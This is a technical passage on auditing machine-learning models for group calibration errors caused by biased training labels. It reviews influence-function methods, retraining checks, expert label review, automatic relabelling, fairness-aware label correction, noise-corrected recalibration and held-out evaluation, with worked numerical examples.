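Jørgensen and colleagues offer two explanations: the network may not have learned the X-rays well, and they calculated the Hessian only for its last layer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

Both experiments trace misclassified examples, which can mislead an auditor checking calibration. Suppose everyone in a group has a 0.80 chance of being ill, but the model gives them a score of 0.70 because doctors missed some cases. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies everyone as ill, so the only misclassified people are the healthy ones. The wrong negative labels from the missed cases lower the group's score, which reduces the loss on those healthy people. The method would therefore rate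 the missed diagnoses as helpful and the correct positive labels as harmful.

### Neural networks and chance in training

The influence formula describes a small move away from one minimum of the loss. A neural network's loss can have many minima, and retraining from scratch may lead to a different one. The formula can then be wrong even if the software calculates it exactly.

For this reason, some researchers no longer use retraining as the reference. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compares influence estimates with the result of optimising further from the trained model without some examples, while penalising changes to the model's outputs and parameters. It cites earlier work in which influence estimates for neural networks matched this restricted response better than they matched leave-one-out retraining. Good agreement with the restricted response is reassuring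 about the mathematics, but an auditor who will correct labels and train a new model from scratch needs to know the effect of retraining.

Some of the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining is due to chance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". Variation between runs easily hides one example's effect, so a low correlation between influence estimates and individual retraining runs doesn't prove that the estimates are wrong. When the researchers removed a fixed subset of a concrete-strength dataset, the change was large enough to see. They predicted the retrained models' outputs by tracking the removal's effect through each step of training, and their predictions were closer to those outputs than the original models' outputs were.

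Chance affects the ranking too, since a label's influence can differ between two networks trained on the same data. Averaging each label's influence over several trained networks makes the ranking more stable.

### Many parameters and unusual examples

Influence estimates can also be inaccurate in logistic regression, which has a single minimum. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this with pictures of trucks and cars. They added a mislabelled test image to the training data, such as a car labelled "truck", and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. Ordinary influence again tended to underestimate the change, and the leverage correction brought the estimates much closer to the actual change.

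The model had 2,048 inputs and 9,600 training images, so a single unusual image could largely determine some of the parameters. The standard formula understates the influence of such images most, so a mislabelled one could rank too low. For film reviews, which had 512 inputs each, the corrected and uncorrected estimates agreed when reviews far outnumbered inputs and diverged as the researchers reduced the number of reviews.

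A second paper gives a rule for the size of the error. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, analysed logistic regression with normally distributed inputs. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of parameters and k the number of examples removed at random. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the typical gap between the influence estimate and a more accurate one that updates the Hessian is

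(k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2)) / n² = √(kd) × (k + d) / n².

The removal itself moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n. Dividing the error by this movement gives a relative error of roughly (k + d)/n. This is about 0.2 for removing one image from the truck and car data, and 0.0001 for removing 50 comments from a million-comment dataset with 50 inputs. The proof requires k and d to be much smaller than √n, which the truck and car data don't satisfy, but the authors expect similar behaviour beyond that range.

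If a group has parameters of its own, the relevant n is the number of examples in the group. In the one-parameter example with 100 patients, removing the ten wrong negatives raises the score by 0.078. The ten influence estimates add up to 0.070, which is 10% too low and consistent with the rule. The estimates have no such shortfall when the same ten patients are relabelled instead.

### Effects that do not add up

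Adding up the influences of similar examples counts the same effect more than once. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* tested this on six combinations of dataset and model, using sets of similar examples. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the sets' effects ranged from strong for logistic regression on handwritten digits to nearly zero for the hardest combinations. Adding a term for each pair of examples raised the correlation by up to 0.67.

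Similar examples tend to have similar influence, so they end up next to each other in a ranking. In one experiment, researchers used influence to choose training images from a pool of 5,000. Small selections came from only a few classes, and models trained on them did worse than models trained on random selections. The top-ranked labels in an audit could also lack variety. If 40 of the top 50 labels belong to near copies of one patient's record, reviewing one of those 40 and the other 10 reveals almost as much as reviewing all 50. Grouping similar examples and reviewing a few from each group would cover more kinds of error.

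Choi and colleagues found much better agreement. When they removed random sets of examples making up 1% to 30% of the training data, summed influence accurately ranked the sets by effect, even for neural networks. Its estimates of the sizes of those effects were less accurate. For logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, applying one correction factor to each set's sum gave an R² of 0.891, where 1 means exact predictions. Splitting each set into two clusters and weighting them separately raised the R² to 0.945.

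The two results are compatible because random sets contain few near copies, and the restricted response that Choi and colleagues used is easier to predict than full retraining. The top of an influence ranking is more like a set of similar examples than a random set, so the less favourable results are the better guide for an audit.

Effects can also cancel in a sum. Choi and colleagues split one set of digit images into two clusters and found that the clusters had opposite effects on the loss for several digits. In an audit, this happens when a group's labels contain both missed cases and false alarms. Correcting the missed cases raises the group's average score, and correcting the false alarms lowers it. The total effect may be close to zero even though both corrections matter for the calibration curve. Auditors should therefore add up the positive and negative effects separately.

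### What retraining shows about individual predictions

Retraining avoids all of these approximations, and it is practical if an influence ranking or a similar method first narrows down which labels to change. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, used this approach to test whether changing a few labels could change a neural network's prediction for one person. They considered only training examples that met conditions they set for each dataset, such as belonging to the same protected group as the person. They ranked these examples by combining two measures: how much each label would affect the person's prediction in a linear regression, and how closely the parts of the network activated by the example matched those activated by the person's data. They then flipped highly ranked labels, retrained, and checked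 whether the prediction changed.

In the three smallest datasets, the researchers flipped one label at a time, and could also try every eligible label to find everyone whose prediction could change. In the other four, they flipped up to 0.1% of the training labels, a limit of 4 to 28 labels depending on the dataset. The table shows how many people each method found whose prediction could change.

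| Dataset | People tested | Kim and colleagues' ranking | Random labels | Most similar examples | Every eligible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Student grades | 121 | 20 | 13 | 10 | 24 |
| German credit | 182 | 38 | 17 | 15 | 38 |
| COMPAS | 200 | 27 | 10 | 5 | – |
| Credit card default | 200 | 18 | 5 | 8 | – |
| Bank marketing | 200 | 24 | 9 | 11 | – |
| Census income | 200 | 44 | 15 | 15 | – |

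A single label could change the prediction for about a fifth of the people in the student and German credit data. In the larger datasets, the ranking succeeded for 9% to 22% of people, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for the other two methods.

Kim and colleagues also describe influence functions as less effective than their method, but they report no success rates for them, so the study doesn't show which approach ranks labels better. They left out the results because the calculation took too long, from just under one hour to 70 hours per person on the student data. The networks used on that data have only about 2,300 parameters, and inverting a Hessian of that size takes seconds, so the long times are probably due more to the software than to the method.

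A changed prediction doesn't show that the flipped labels were wrong, since nobody knew which labels in these datasets were errors. It is also only weak evidence that those particular labels matter. Kim and colleagues fixed the random seed, so each set of labels produced one network. In the larger datasets, they retrained the network up to a maximum of 40 to 280 times per person and counted a success if any run changed the prediction. For someone close to the cut-off, a new seed might change the prediction even with no labels flipped. The comparison with random labels partly allows for this, because random flips had the same number of attempts.

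### A retraining check for calibration

An auditor can use the same idea to test an influence ranking for a group, with several seeds and with calibration as the outcome:

1. Divide the held-out set in two, and use only the first part to calculate influence.
2. Flip the top-ranked labels in the group, for example the first 50, and retrain with 20 different seeds.
3. For each seed, also flip 50 labels chosen at random from the same group and retrain. Choose a new random set each time.
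4. Measure the group's calibration on the second part of the held-out set, and subtract the result for the random labels from the result for the top-ranked ones.

The held-out set needs two parts because a ranking of labels can fit chance errors. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated group of 100 people has an average ECE of about 0.10. An influence calculation on those 100 people will find labels to change that reduce this ECE, and the ECE for the same people will probably fall after retraining, even though the group was already perfectly calibrated.

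The random labels should match the top-ranked ones in recorded value as well as group. If the top 50 are all recorded negatives, flipping them raises the group's scores, but so does flipping any other 50 recorded negatives. Comparing the top 50 with a random mixture of positives and negatives would attribute to the ranking an effect that comes only from the direction of the flips.

If an unregularised logistic regression has a separate parameter for the group, the auditor can't use the signed error to tell the two sets apart, because all the group's recorded negatives have the same effect on the average score. The auditor then has to compare calibration curves or a debiased calibration error.

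Suppose the top-ranked labels reduce a group's calibration error by an average of 0.018 more than the random ones, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds. With 20 seeds, the 95% interval runs from about 0.009 to 0.027, but with four seeds, it includes zero. The auditor should also bootstrap the held-out people, as in any comparison of retrained models.

If the top-ranked labels do no better than random ones, the ranking adds nothing beyond the group and the direction of the correction. If they do better but the effect is only half the size the influence estimates predicted, the order may still be useful, but the predicted sizes aren't useful. Repeating the check with 10, 25 and 100 labels shows where the sum of the estimates stops being reliable. To test an estimate of the effect of removing examples, the auditor should remove them instead of flipping their labels.

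A ranking can pass this check even if most of the labels it selects are correct. In the group of 100 patients with 30 recorded negatives, flipping any ten of them raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80 and reduces the true calibration error to zero. A random ten would include only three or four of the missed diagnoses, so six or seven healthy patients would be wrongly labelled positive. Choi and colleagues warn against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, and an improvement in calibration after retraining isn't definitive evidence about them either.

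The auditor can test more directly whether the ranking finds wrong labels by planting errors in their own data. The planted errors should follow the suspected pattern. If doctors seem to miss cases in a group with 700 recorded positives and 300 recorded negatives, the auditor can relabel 70 of the positives as negative, retrain, and recalculate the ranking. Planted errors now make up 19% of the group's recorded negatives, so a random 50 would contain nine or ten of them. A ranking with 25 in its top 50 is useful, but the auditor should also try ranking by training loss, which is much easier to calculate and may find just as many. Either list may contain more wrong labels than the count suggests, because the test treats errors that were already in the data as correct labels.

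## Correcting the labels and checking the result

Once an audit has linked a group's calibration error to wrong training labels, there are four ways to respond. Experts can review the suspect labels, or a program can flip them automatically. Training can also account for each group's rate of label errors without correcting individual labels, and recalibration can adjust the scores of a finished model.

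| Remedy | What it requires | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | People who can establish the true label | A small group, where a few dozen labels matter |
| Automatic relabelling | A ranking in which most of the flipped labels are wrong | A large dataset with errors that are easy to recognise |
| Training with error rates | Each group's miss rate and false-alarm rate | Errors too numerous or too well hidden to correct one by one |
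| Recalibration | Correct or noise-corrected held-out labels from every group | A model that nobody can retrain |

### Expert review

Adebayo and colleagues intended their influence ranking as a list for experts to inspect, but no experts took part in their tests. An auditor who uses the ranking this way has to decide how many labels to send for review.

The size of the gap gives a first estimate of how many labels need correcting. If a group has its own parameter in the model and 1,000 training examples, raising its average score by 0.05 takes 50 corrections. If about half of the top-ranked labels are wrong, the experts need to review about 100. They can work in batches and stop when the share of errors in a batch is no higher than in a random sample of labels.

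That comparison requires a control, such as a random sample of labels from the same group. Suppose a group has 300 recorded negatives, and experts review the 50 that rank highest and 50 chosen at random from all 300. They find 25 errors in the first set and nine in the second. The difference in error rates is 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 50, so the ranking is useful. Based on the random sample, about 54 of the 300 labels are wrong, give or take 30, so the top 50 probably contain only about half of the errors.

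The auditor should mix the two sets and hide the model's scores, the ranking and the recorded labels from the experts. Suppose 25 of the top 50 labels are wrong, and experts who can see the model's score wrongly agree with it on one in five of the correct labels. They will report 30 errors, but five of those labels were correct. Hiding the patient's group where possible also helps, because an expert who knows that a patient is a woman may repeat the original doctor's mistake.

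Reviewing labels in only one direction can make calibration worse even if every correction is right. Suppose 500 of a group's 1,000 members are positive, but 50 of them are recorded as negative (misses) and 50 negatives are recorded as positive (false alarms). The errors cancel out, so the recorded share of positives is still 50%. If chance variation in the held-out set makes the scores look too low, the ranking will put recorded negatives first for review. Correcting all 50 misses and none of the false alarms would raise the recorded share to 55%, although the true share is 50%. Reviewing a random control sample of both recorded positives and recorded negatives would reveal the false alarms.

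Reviewing some labels can also help correct the rest. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) describes a method by Tjandra and Wiens in which a clinician checks the charts of a small subset of patients. The subset includes both correct and incorrect labels, so a model can learn which kinds of patient are likely to have wrong ones. Training then uses all the data but weights each example's loss according to how likely its label is to be wrong.

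### Automatic relabelling

Adebayo and colleagues tested automatic relabelling on logistic regression models trained with 20% of labels wrong. They ranked the training examples by how much their labels influenced calibration, flipped the labels of the top 20%, and trained for one more pass through the data. Calibration improved in every group, most in the smallest, and the average training loss fell. They give no figures for these improvements.

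The result is hard to interpret without a comparison model trained for the extra epoch on the original labels. The fall in training loss is also weak evidence. If Adebayo and colleagues measured the loss on the new labels, flipping any label that contradicted the model's score would have lowered it, even if the original label was correct.

The test also flipped far more labels than the 50 that the ranking experiment had checked, about 22,000 of them in the income data. If a share q of the flipped labels were wrong, the share of wrong labels in the whole dataset afterwards is

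0.4 × (1 − q).

With q at 0.71, the figure for the top 50 in the census data, the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to about 12%. With q at 0.5, the share stays at 20%, and if the ranking is no better than chance, it rises to 32%. Flipping a set of labels reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the set is wrong. An auditor can check whether it is by asking experts to review a random sample of the proposed flips before making them.

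#### The theorem behind it

Adebayo and colleagues also present a theorem that relabelling all the training examples in a group that influence identifies as harmful, and then retraining, cannot raise the group's calibration error on the test set. The proof combines two earlier results. The first is Liu and colleagues' upper bound on a group's calibration error, which under squared loss is twice the square root of the excess risk within the group. The second, from *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022), concerns the loss on the test set, which relabelling is supposed to lower. A lower loss gives a lower upper bound, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude from this that the calibration error is lower too.

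That conclusion doesn't follow, because a quantity can rise while its upper bound falls. Suppose half of a group's patients have a 0.9 chance of being ill and the other half have a 0.3 chance. A model that predicts 0.6 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, with an excess risk of 0.09. A second model predicts 0.8 for the first half and 0.4 for the other. This reduces the excess risk to 0.01 and the bound from 0.60 to 0.20, but raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.10.

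The second result doesn't fit the theorem either, because Kong and colleagues choose labels by their influence on loss, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, whereas the theorem is about labels chosen by their influence on calibration. Flipping a label can improve calibration while increasing loss.

The theorem also fails in the earlier example of 100 patients who all score 0.70. Flipping any one of the 30 recorded negatives on its own would reduce the calibration error. Following the theorem means flipping all 30, which doubles the error from 0.10 to 0.20. Automatic relabelling may still work in practice, but only retraining the model and measuring its calibration can show whether it does.

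#### How flipping correct labels can appear to work

An influence ranking can fit chance errors in the held-out set, so flipping correct labels can look like an improvement. Suppose a group's 100 training labels are all correct, 80 of them are positive, and the model correctly scores everyone in the group 0.80. In a held-out sample of 100 people from the group, 86 happen to be positive, so the scores look 0.06 too low. About one sample in twelve will have at least 86 positives. Flipping six correct negative labels to positive raises the score to 0.86, which reduces the measured error to zero but increases the true error from zero to 0.06.

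*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) reports that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can reverse a model's prediction for a chosen test case. Kim and colleagues review methods for correcting labels alongside attacks on machine learning systems that also work by changing training labels. An improvement on the cases used to choose which labels to change therefore doesn't show whether the changes corrected the labels or damaged them.

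#### Correction methods that target other measures

Some automatic methods account for demographic groups but are not designed to improve calibration. Fair-OBNC, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, is designed for demographic parity, which requires the same share of positives in every group. It builds on OBNC, a method that trains many classifiers on the recorded labels, finds the examples where most of the classifiers' predictions differ from the label, and flips the labels with the largest majorities against them. Fair-OBNC flips a label only if doing so brings the groups' shares of positive labels closer together.

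This goal creates label errors if the groups' true rates of illness differ. Suppose every label is correct, and 80% of group A's 900 patients and 50% of group B's 100 patients are ill, so 77% of all patients are ill. With a tolerance of 5%, Fair-OBNC could relabel 23 of B's healthy patients as ill. A model that takes group as an input would then give B's patients a score of 0.73 instead of 0.50.

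Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided this problem in their test. They used data on fraudulent bank account applications and shuffled the applicants' ages, so people aged 50 or over had the same true fraud rate as younger people. They then flipped labels only in the older group. The next table shows the results of flipping 20% of that group's labels. The first column of figures follows from the flip rate and the roughly equal group sizes.

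| Share of labels that are wrong | Before correction | OBNC | Fair-OBNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10% | 19% | 8% |
| Older, legitimate | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| Older, fraudulent | 20% | 89% | 40% |
| Younger, legitimate | 0% | 19% | 4% |
| Younger, fraudulent | 0% | 90% | 0% |

OBNC nearly doubled the number of errors. It flips a fixed number of labels, on average about 27% of the dataset in these tests, and with real errors nobody knows the right number in advance. Fair-OBNC slightly reduced the number of errors but doubled the miss rate among older applicants. Only about 1% of applications were fraudulent, so these misses barely affect the total error count. They would matter for calibration, because a model trained on these labels would learn to treat fraud by older applicants as legitimate.

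Sulaiman and Roy's method, GFLC, ranks labels by a weighted sum of the model's uncertainty, the label's disagreement with the labels of similar examples, and the gain in demographic parity from flipping it. The disagreement has the largest weight. Sulaiman and Roy note that it tends to be higher for examples in sparsely represented parts of the data, so correct labels in a small group could be at greater risk of being flipped.

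On the same fraud data with 20% of the older group's labels flipped, GFLC led to an AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.752 for Fair-OBNC. The comparison is biased towards GFLC because the Fair-OBNC figure is an average over 50 randomly chosen settings. AUC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, so it depends only on the order of the scores, and halving every score would leave it unchanged. Neither paper measured calibration, so an auditor should test it separately before choosing either method to improve it.

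### Training with each group's error rates

If the error rates are known, training can aim at the true labels without identifying the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues designed a regulariser, an extra penalty added to the training loss, that pushes a model towards group sufficiency on the true labels. It is based on conditional mutual information:

I = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, G).

The first term is the uncertainty about the true label Y that remains once we know the score S, and the second is what remains once we also know the group G. Under group sufficiency, knowing the group adds nothing, so I is zero. For yes/no labels, Zhang and colleagues prove that

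a group's sufficiency gap ≤ √(I / 2w),

where w is the group's share of the population. In the earlier example, a score of 0.56 meant a true chance of 0.59 for the 90% of patients in group A and 0.80 for the 10% in group B. There I is 0.009, so the bound for B is 0.21, and the actual gap is 0.19. The bound is looser for smaller groups, as in Liu and colleagues' result.

True labels are missing, so the method estimates I from recorded ones. Training repeats three steps on successive batches of examples:

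1. Two small helper models learn to predict the true label, one from the main model's score and the other from the score and the group. The distortion formula converts each helper's prediction into the chance of a positive recorded label, so the helpers can learn from recorded labels.
2. The difference between the helpers' losses, corrected for the group's error rates, gives an estimate of I.
3. The main model changes its parameters to reduce its ordinary loss plus a multiple of that estimate.

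Once in use, the model doesn't need a person's group as an input. This suits organisations that can't use group membership in decisions, although they still need to have it for the people in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the regulariser on four tabular datasets after introducing errors in one group. The table shows the average sufficiency gap on correct test labels for models trained with ordinary log loss, with the paper's uncertainty figures in brackets.

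| Prediction task | No regulariser | With regulariser | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income band | 0.040 (0.003) | 0.033 (0.001) | 0.003 (0.000) |
| Income of $50,000 or more | 0.029 (0.003) | 0.016 (0.004) | 0.013 (0.001) |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.108 (0.003) | 0.072 (0.026) | 0.018 (0.009) |
| Rate of violent crime | 0.075 (0.011) | 0.065 (0.007) | 0.046 (0.010) |

The gap shrank in all four settings, but in most of them by less than half as much as it would have with correct labels. For income bands, the regulariser removed about a fifth of the excess. For the bar exam it removed about 40%, though the uncertainty of 0.026 is large relative to the improvement of 0.036. Each setting had only three runs, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are generally wide.

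The regulariser was also tried with other losses. The smallest sufficiency gap for the bar exam, 0.050, came from a model with an AUC of 0.257, which is worse than random guessing. A small gap is therefore not enough on its own. With one loss, the regulariser raised the gap for income bands from 0.030 to 0.054.

Zhang and colleagues also worked under better conditions than most auditors can expect. They supplied the true error rates and used correct validation labels to choose between versions of each model. When they estimated the rates with confident learning, the regulariser still generally reduced the gap, but it helped predictive performance less. Without correct validation labels, they had to accept either worse predictions or slightly larger gaps. An auditor with no reliable estimate of the rates should use the available expert time to get one before trying this method.

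#### Fairness constraints are not a substitute

Requiring equal treatment of the groups during training can go wrong if it ignores the label error rates. Wang and colleagues showed this with a constraint that both groups have the same true positive rate. In income data, they flipped 30% of the women's labels and left the men's labels correct.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
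|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97% | 96% | 92% | 98% |
| False positive rate | 53% | 78% | 47% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 88% | 80% | 73% |

The constraint made the true positive rates more similar by making the model classify far more people as positive. Accuracy fell most for men, although their labels had no planted errors.

A simple case shows why. Suppose two groups are identical, half of each is positive, and a share e of the second group's labels flips in both directions. If the model treats the groups alike, its true positive rate on the second group's recorded labels is

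(1 − e) × true positive rate + e × false positive rate.

In the first group, the recorded rate is the actual true positive rate. The two can be equal only if the true and false positive rates are the same, which means the model is no better than guessing.

Wang and colleagues also correct the constraint, using a formula that converts recorded rates into true ones. The formula assumes that, given the recorded label, the model's prediction is independent of the true label. This assumption fails for a perfect classifier. If the classes are equally common and 30% of labels are flipped, the classifier's recorded true and false positive rates are 0.7 and 0.3. The formula converts these into a true positive rate of 0.58, but the actual rate is 1. Their corrected loss doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the safer part of their method.

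### Recalibration

Recalibration changes the scores after training, so it works even for a model bought from another company. It can't separate two people whom the model scores the same, even if one is much more likely to be ill, so it can only make each score right on average across the people who receive it.

Hanada and Futami compared three ways of adjusting scores. Fixed-bin recalibration replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin. Platt scaling fits an intercept and a slope, as in the calibration check described earlier. Temperature scaling uses a single parameter to move all scores towards or away from 0.5.

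They trained several kinds of model on correct labels from four datasets, then simulated two to four annotators who made mistakes on the held-out examples. They recalibrated each model twice, first to the annotators' average labels and then to labels corrected for estimated error rates, as in noise-corrected ECE. The table shows the fixed-bin results, measured on the original labels of separate test examples.

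| Dataset | ECE before recalibration | Fitted to noisy labels | Fitted to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| Credit default | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| Mortgage applications | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| Medical expenditure | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

Ordinary recalibration worsened calibration on three of the four datasets, because it moved the scores towards the annotators' mistakes. Corrected Platt scaling improved calibration on all four, but corrected temperature scaling raised the ECE on the medical data from 0.107 to 0.121. One likely reason is that its single parameter can't lower scores that are too high on both sides of 0.5.

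Hanada and Futami did not report results by group, and they applied the same error rates to everyone. Under label bias, the auditor has to correct each group's labels with that group's error rates. In the earlier example where all 1,000 patients score 0.74, recalibrating to the recorded labels would lower group B's score to 0.56. Recalibrating to the corrected labels would instead raise both groups' scores to the true value, 0.80.

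#### Small groups and multicalibration

Adjusting each group separately is risky when a group has few held-out examples. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for a group of 100, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fixed-bin recalibration with ten bins would replace each accurate score with the share of positive labels among about ten people, which would be wrong by about 0.10 on average. A single shift for the whole group would introduce an average error of about 0.03. So for a group of this size, a shift is usually the most the data can support.

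The auditor can also apply only part of the shift. If a group's scores look 0.10 too low, with a standard error of 0.04, and real errors in similar groups typically have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best estimate of the true error is

0.10 × 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.04²) = 0.06.

Hanada and Futami prove an upper limit on the ECE after fixed-bin recalibration, but it is too loose to be useful here. For 100 people, ten bins and a known miss rate of 30%, the limit at 95% confidence is about 1.16, even though ECE cannot exceed 1. With 20,000 people, the limit falls to 0.08.

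Multicalibration extends recalibration to many overlapping groups, such as women, people over 60, and women over 60. A program searches for a group and score range in which the average score is wrong, adjusts those scores, and repeats until no remaining error exceeds a set limit. Each combination of group and score range needs enough examples. A group of 200 split evenly into ten ranges has 20 people in each, so the observed outcome rate has a standard error of about 0.11 near a score of 0.5.

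Zhang and colleagues included multicalibration in their comparison. On the bar exam and crime data, its AUC was 0.500, so its scores distinguished positives from negatives no better than chance. It clearly reduced the sufficiency gap only in the $50,000 income task, from 0.029 to 0.017. They attribute the poor results to the method's need for large samples and to their way of preparing the labels, which flipped labels at random until their frequencies matched the estimated true ones.

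Flipping labels at random marks many patients as ill who are not. In group B, 24 of the 44 patients recorded as negative are ill. Flipping 24 of those 44 labels at random gives the right total, but on average only 13 of the flipped patients are ill. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against multicalibration. An auditor with large groups could run multicalibration on corrected labels, but for a group of 100 a single shift is safer.

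### Measuring the final result

Whatever the remedy, the auditor needs two held-out sets. The auditor uses the first to calculate influence, decide how many labels to change, fit any recalibration and choose between remedies. The second is for the final measurement and should not affect any of those choices. In the example where flipping six correct negatives seemed to remove an error of 0.06, a second set would on average show that the flips had created an error of that size.

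The second set loses this protection if the auditor returns to it after every failed attempt. Suppose ten remedies have no real effect, and their measured improvements vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the ten will appear to improve calibration by about 0.03. If the final measurement is disappointing and the auditor resumes work, they need fresh data to measure the next version.

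The final set also needs correct labels, or an unbiased correction for label errors. Experts should review all of these labels or a random sample from each group. If they check only the cases where the new model disagrees with the recorded label, they will correct the errors that make the model look worse but miss those that make it look better.

Splitting the data leaves few people from a small group in each set, since 200 held-out people become two sets of 100. Cross-fitting reduces this problem. The auditor divides the people into five parts, carries out the whole remedy using four of them for tracing, measures the result on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used for measurement. Hanada and Futami used a similar scheme to estimate ECE from noisy labels. For a calibrated model, the average error was 0.013, compared with 0.020 when they split the sample in half. For a relabelling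 remedy, cross-fitting means choosing labels and retraining five times. The result describes the procedure's average performance, not that of one particular model.

The auditor should compare the old and new models on the same people and report the results for every group, including groups whose labels nobody changed. In the earlier case, 80% of group A's 900 patients are ill but only half of group B's 100 are, and a model that can't tell the groups apart gives everyone 0.72. Correcting every wrong label raises that score to 0.77, which reduces the average error but increases group B's. A's scores go from 0.08 too low to 0.03 too low, while B's go from 0.22 too high to 0.27 too high. Further work on the labels wouldn't fix the remaining error, because it arises from inputs that don't distinguish the two groups.

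For each group, the report should give the number of labels changed in each direction, the signed error before and after with its interval, and the calibration curve or a debiased calibration error. It should also give the AUC, to show whether the remedy has reduced the model's ability to rank people. If a small group's interval still includes errors large enough to affect decisions, the auditor should call that group's result uncertain, even if the estimate has moved closer to zero.
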